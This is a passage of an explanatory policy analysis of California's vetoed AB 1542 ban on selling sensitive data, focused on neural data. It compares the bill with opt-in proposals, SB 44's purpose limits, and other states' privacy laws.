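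A customer could therefore still have told a headband maker to send sleep recordings to a doctor or another app. But a direction can be hard to tell from consent. Pressing a button labeled "send my recordings to my doctor" is clearly a direction. If the button read "send my recordings to our research partners and get $100 off", the maker could claim that the customer had directed the disclosure, while a regulator would probably call it a sale with consent. The CCPA requires the disclosure to be intentional, but that doesn't fully separate direction from consent.

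AB 1542's text also left unclear whether its ban covered all neural data. Ward placed the ban in the same section of the Civil Code as the right to limit, so the exclusion for data that isn't used to infer characteristics might have applied to the ban too. If it did, a company whose headset only moves a cursor could have sold the recordings of anyone who hadn't opted out. CalPrivacy might have argued that selling is a kind of processing, and that a company selling recordings to a buyer who wants to study people's moods shares that purpose.

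Businesses could probably still have passed on neural data in two other ways. The CCPA doesn't treat the transfer of customer data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, so a failing startup's recordings could have gone to whoever bought the company. It also doesn't protect data that a business has properly stripped of identifying details, though that may be hard to do with brain recordings if, as Senator Becker feared, they can be used to identify people.

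AB 1542 passed the Assembly on May 27 by 42 to 19, one vote more than it needed, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on the suspense file on August 3 and released it ten days later by 5 to 2. The bill gained two votes when the Assembly voted again after the Senate's amendments, and it reached Newsom on September 9.

### The case for a ban

Consumer Reports, another co-sponsor, argued that selling sensitive information leads to stalking, identity theft and predatory targeting. These harms are easier to connect to addresses and Social Security numbers than to brain waves. In the group's *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*, policy analyst Matt Schwartz called the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers".

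The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), or CalPrivacy, voted on May 1 to support the bill, as its staff had recommended in a memo titled *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026). The memo's main practical argument was that a ban would protect everyone automatically, including people who never find the opt-out link. A ban would also leave fewer copies of the data for hackers to steal.

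The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy used a Consumer Reports study to show how much work opting out involves. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Facebook information about each of the study's 709 participants, and hardly anyone could contact that many. But the study counted all kinds of personal information, and almost certainly no company holds a typical Californian's brain recordings today. Someone who owns a single headband can opt out much more easily, at least until the maker sells the recordings.

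A coalition of privacy and civil rights groups argued that asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem either. They said consent forms typically don't explain who will receive the data, people often have to agree before they can use a product at all, and they see so many requests that agreeing has lost its meaning. The groups added that nobody can get the data back once a company has sold it.

This argument is stronger for neural data than for most other kinds. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Assembly committee that privacy law assumes people understand what their data reveals when they disclose it. Machine learning undermines that assumption by letting companies draw compromising conclusions from data that looks harmless. Someone who agrees to the sale of sleep recordings in 2027 may know what companies can infer from them with that year's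 software, but can't know what a buyer will infer from the same files in 2035.

### The case for opt-in consent

The California Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups wanted to let customers decide through an opt-in rule, which bars a company from selling sensitive information until the customer agrees. They compared this to the way phones already ask before an app can use someone's location.

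The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association for advertising technology companies, went further in its *AB 1542 – Veto Request* (2026), asking Newsom to veto the ban and urging lawmakers to require opt-in consent for any processing of sensitive information, including sales. It argued that advertising based on health and location data makes people aware of treatments, pays for free apps and helps small businesses reach customers.

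Its evidence for these benefits is uneven. It cited a randomized trial with hundreds of thousands of users in which tailored health advertisements led people to look for more health information. The trial supports the claim that such advertising can work, but it doesn't show that advertisers need to buy sensitive data for this. The letter doesn't mention neural data.

The initiative also told Newsom that digital advertising businesses use health or precise location data only with informed consent. The Federal Trade Commission's cases cast doubt on whether this is true of the whole industry. One of its 2024 orders prohibited the company InMarket from selling or sharing precise location data, and InMarket later opposed AB 1542 unless lawmakers amended it.

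The chamber's coalition also warned that a ban could stop a car from transmitting its location after a crash and disrupt cloud storage and fraud prevention. The Assembly committee's staff replied that the CCPA's definition of "sharing" covers only advertising, so the bill would not affect these activities. That answer was incomplete because AB 1542 also banned selling, which the CCPA does not limit to advertising. Merchants who pool customers' data to detect fraud might be selling it, since each gets something valuable in return. Cloud storage was a weaker example because a storage vendor is normally a service provider rather than a buyer.

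For neurotechnology, the bill's effect on medical research is a more relevant concern than its effect on advertising. Researchers might want to buy recordings from a headband maker to study epilepsy or sleep disorders. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, noted that the CCPA's existing exemptions would still apply, including one for medical research. A company using the recordings to develop a commercial product might not qualify for that exemption.

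Opponents also made a quasi-constitutional argument against the ban. Voters approved the present version of the CCPA in 2020 and let the Legislature amend it by majority vote only if the changes further the law's purposes, which include giving people control over how businesses use their information. Advertising groups argued that a ban abandoned the voters' approach by removing the choice to permit a sale. The Senate committee's staff answered that stronger protection furthered the law's purpose of protecting privacy. A court might well have agreed with the staff, because the voters also listed privacy itself among the rights they wanted to protect, but a company could have used the advertising groups' argument to challenge the ban.

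### What the veto leaves possible

Law360 quotes Newsom as objecting to a "categorical ban", which is consistent with the business groups' complaint that AB 1542 overrode people's choices. He might still have vetoed an opt-in bill, and his successor will decide whether to sign the next bill.

Lawmakers could also try to ban the sale of only neural data. AB 1542 covered everything from passport numbers to the contents of text messages, and most of the opposition came from industries that rely on location and health data. A narrower ban would affect few existing businesses, but it would depend more heavily on the definition of neural data. Companies would have a new reason to argue that a fatigue score isn't neural data, whereas the current right to opt out applies to the score whether or not it counts as neural data.

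### What other states do

California passed a general privacy law early, but most states that followed chose a stricter rule for sensitive data. In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted 19 other states with general privacy laws. Sixteen required businesses to get opt-in consent before selling or sharing sensitive data, and Maryland had a ban. The Network Advertising Initiative told Newsom that every comprehensive state law except California's requires opt-in consent for health data, but the committee's count leaves two other states with neither an opt-in rule nor a ban.

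Maryland's law is stricter than AB 1542 in one respect. Businesses there can't sell sensitive data, and they can collect or process it only when strictly necessary for a product or service the customer requested, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. A Maryland company could therefore break the law by using customers' health data for its own advertising, even if it sold none of it. Maryland's 2024 law didn't name neural data as sensitive, but brain recordings could still qualify if a company used them to identify a health condition.

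Consumer Reports lists Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia as states that banned or heavily restricted the sale of "certain sensitive information" in 2026. In 2025, Oregon banned the sale of data that locates a person or device to within 1,750 feet, but that ban does not cover neural data.

Connecticut and Delaware are the most likely to restrict the sale of neural data, because both classify it as sensitive. The four 2026 laws should not all be read as bans on such sales. Virginia's attempt to protect neural data failed.

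How well a state law limits the sale of neural data depends on both its sale rule and its definition of neural data. Colorado requires consent before a business processes sensitive data, but its definition covers neural data only when it is used for identification, so a company there could sell mood estimates from EEG without asking. California protects far more kinds of neural data but lets companies sell it until the customer objects.

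### Whether a ban on sales would stop a large company

The Network Advertising Initiative shared Farahany's doubt that a ban on sales would restrain a company as large as Meta, but gave it as a reason to veto AB 1542. It argued that the bill would hurt small publishers, which need outside partners to sell advertising, while the largest platforms could offer similar services without passing data to anyone.

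SB 44, by Senator Tom Umberg, would have allowed companies to use data from a brain-computer interface only for the purpose for which they collected it, and required them to delete the data once it had served that purpose. The bill died on February 2, 2026, just after the deadline for bills from 2025 to pass their first house.

Suppose a large company runs a social network and sells an EEG headset for controlling smart glasses. It finds that a certain brain response predicts which products a wearer will buy, and it uses that response to choose the advertisements the wearer sees on its network. Advertisers pay the company to reach likely buyers but never receive any recordings.

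AB 1542 wouldn't have stopped the company from using the signals for advertising, because no third party gets the data. The wearer could use the CCPA's right to limit the use of sensitive information, but would have to know about the practice and object. SB 44 would have barred the company from taking signals it collected to control the glasses and using them for advertising. The company would also have had to delete each signal after carrying out the command, leaving it little to analyze.

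Farahany is therefore right about sale bans, and SB 44 addressed the problem she described. But a company could have named advertising as one of its purposes from the start, then claimed to be keeping to the original purpose. Under the deletion rule, it would also have been unclear when a purpose ends. Someone who wears a headband to track changes in sleep over several years needs the old recordings, and a company that promises to "improve our products" could try to keep them indefinitely.

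SB 44's focus on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) might also have left out some devices. Some wristbands detect nerve signals in the arm, and a sleep headband may record brain activity without controlling anything. Their makers could have argued that these devices aren't BCIs.

The table compares the options for an adult whose headset records neural data that the company uses to infer something about the wearer. Every option except SB 44 is a version of the CCPA, so its requirement that uses be necessary and proportionate would also apply.

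| Rule | May the company sell the recordings? | May it use them for its own targeted advertising? |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Yes, until the customer opts out | Yes, until the customer limits the use |
| Opt-in for sales, as the chamber proposed | Only if the customer agrees | Yes, until the customer limits the use |
| Opt-in for all processing, as the advertising initiative proposed | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer agrees |
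| AB 1542's ban | No, unless the customer directs the disclosure | Yes, until the customer limits the use |
| SB 44's purpose limit | Only if it collected them for that purpose | Only if it collected them for that purpose |

As written, the advertising industry's proposal would have restricted large companies more than the ban the industry opposed. In practice, though, a company with a popular product can get most customers to click "agree", especially if the headset won't work otherwise. AB 1542 would have threatened a small startup that planned to make its money by selling data more than SB 44, which might have let the startup name selling as its purpose from the beginning. A law that combined the two bills, banning sales and strictly limiting the company's own uses, would have covered both kinds of business.
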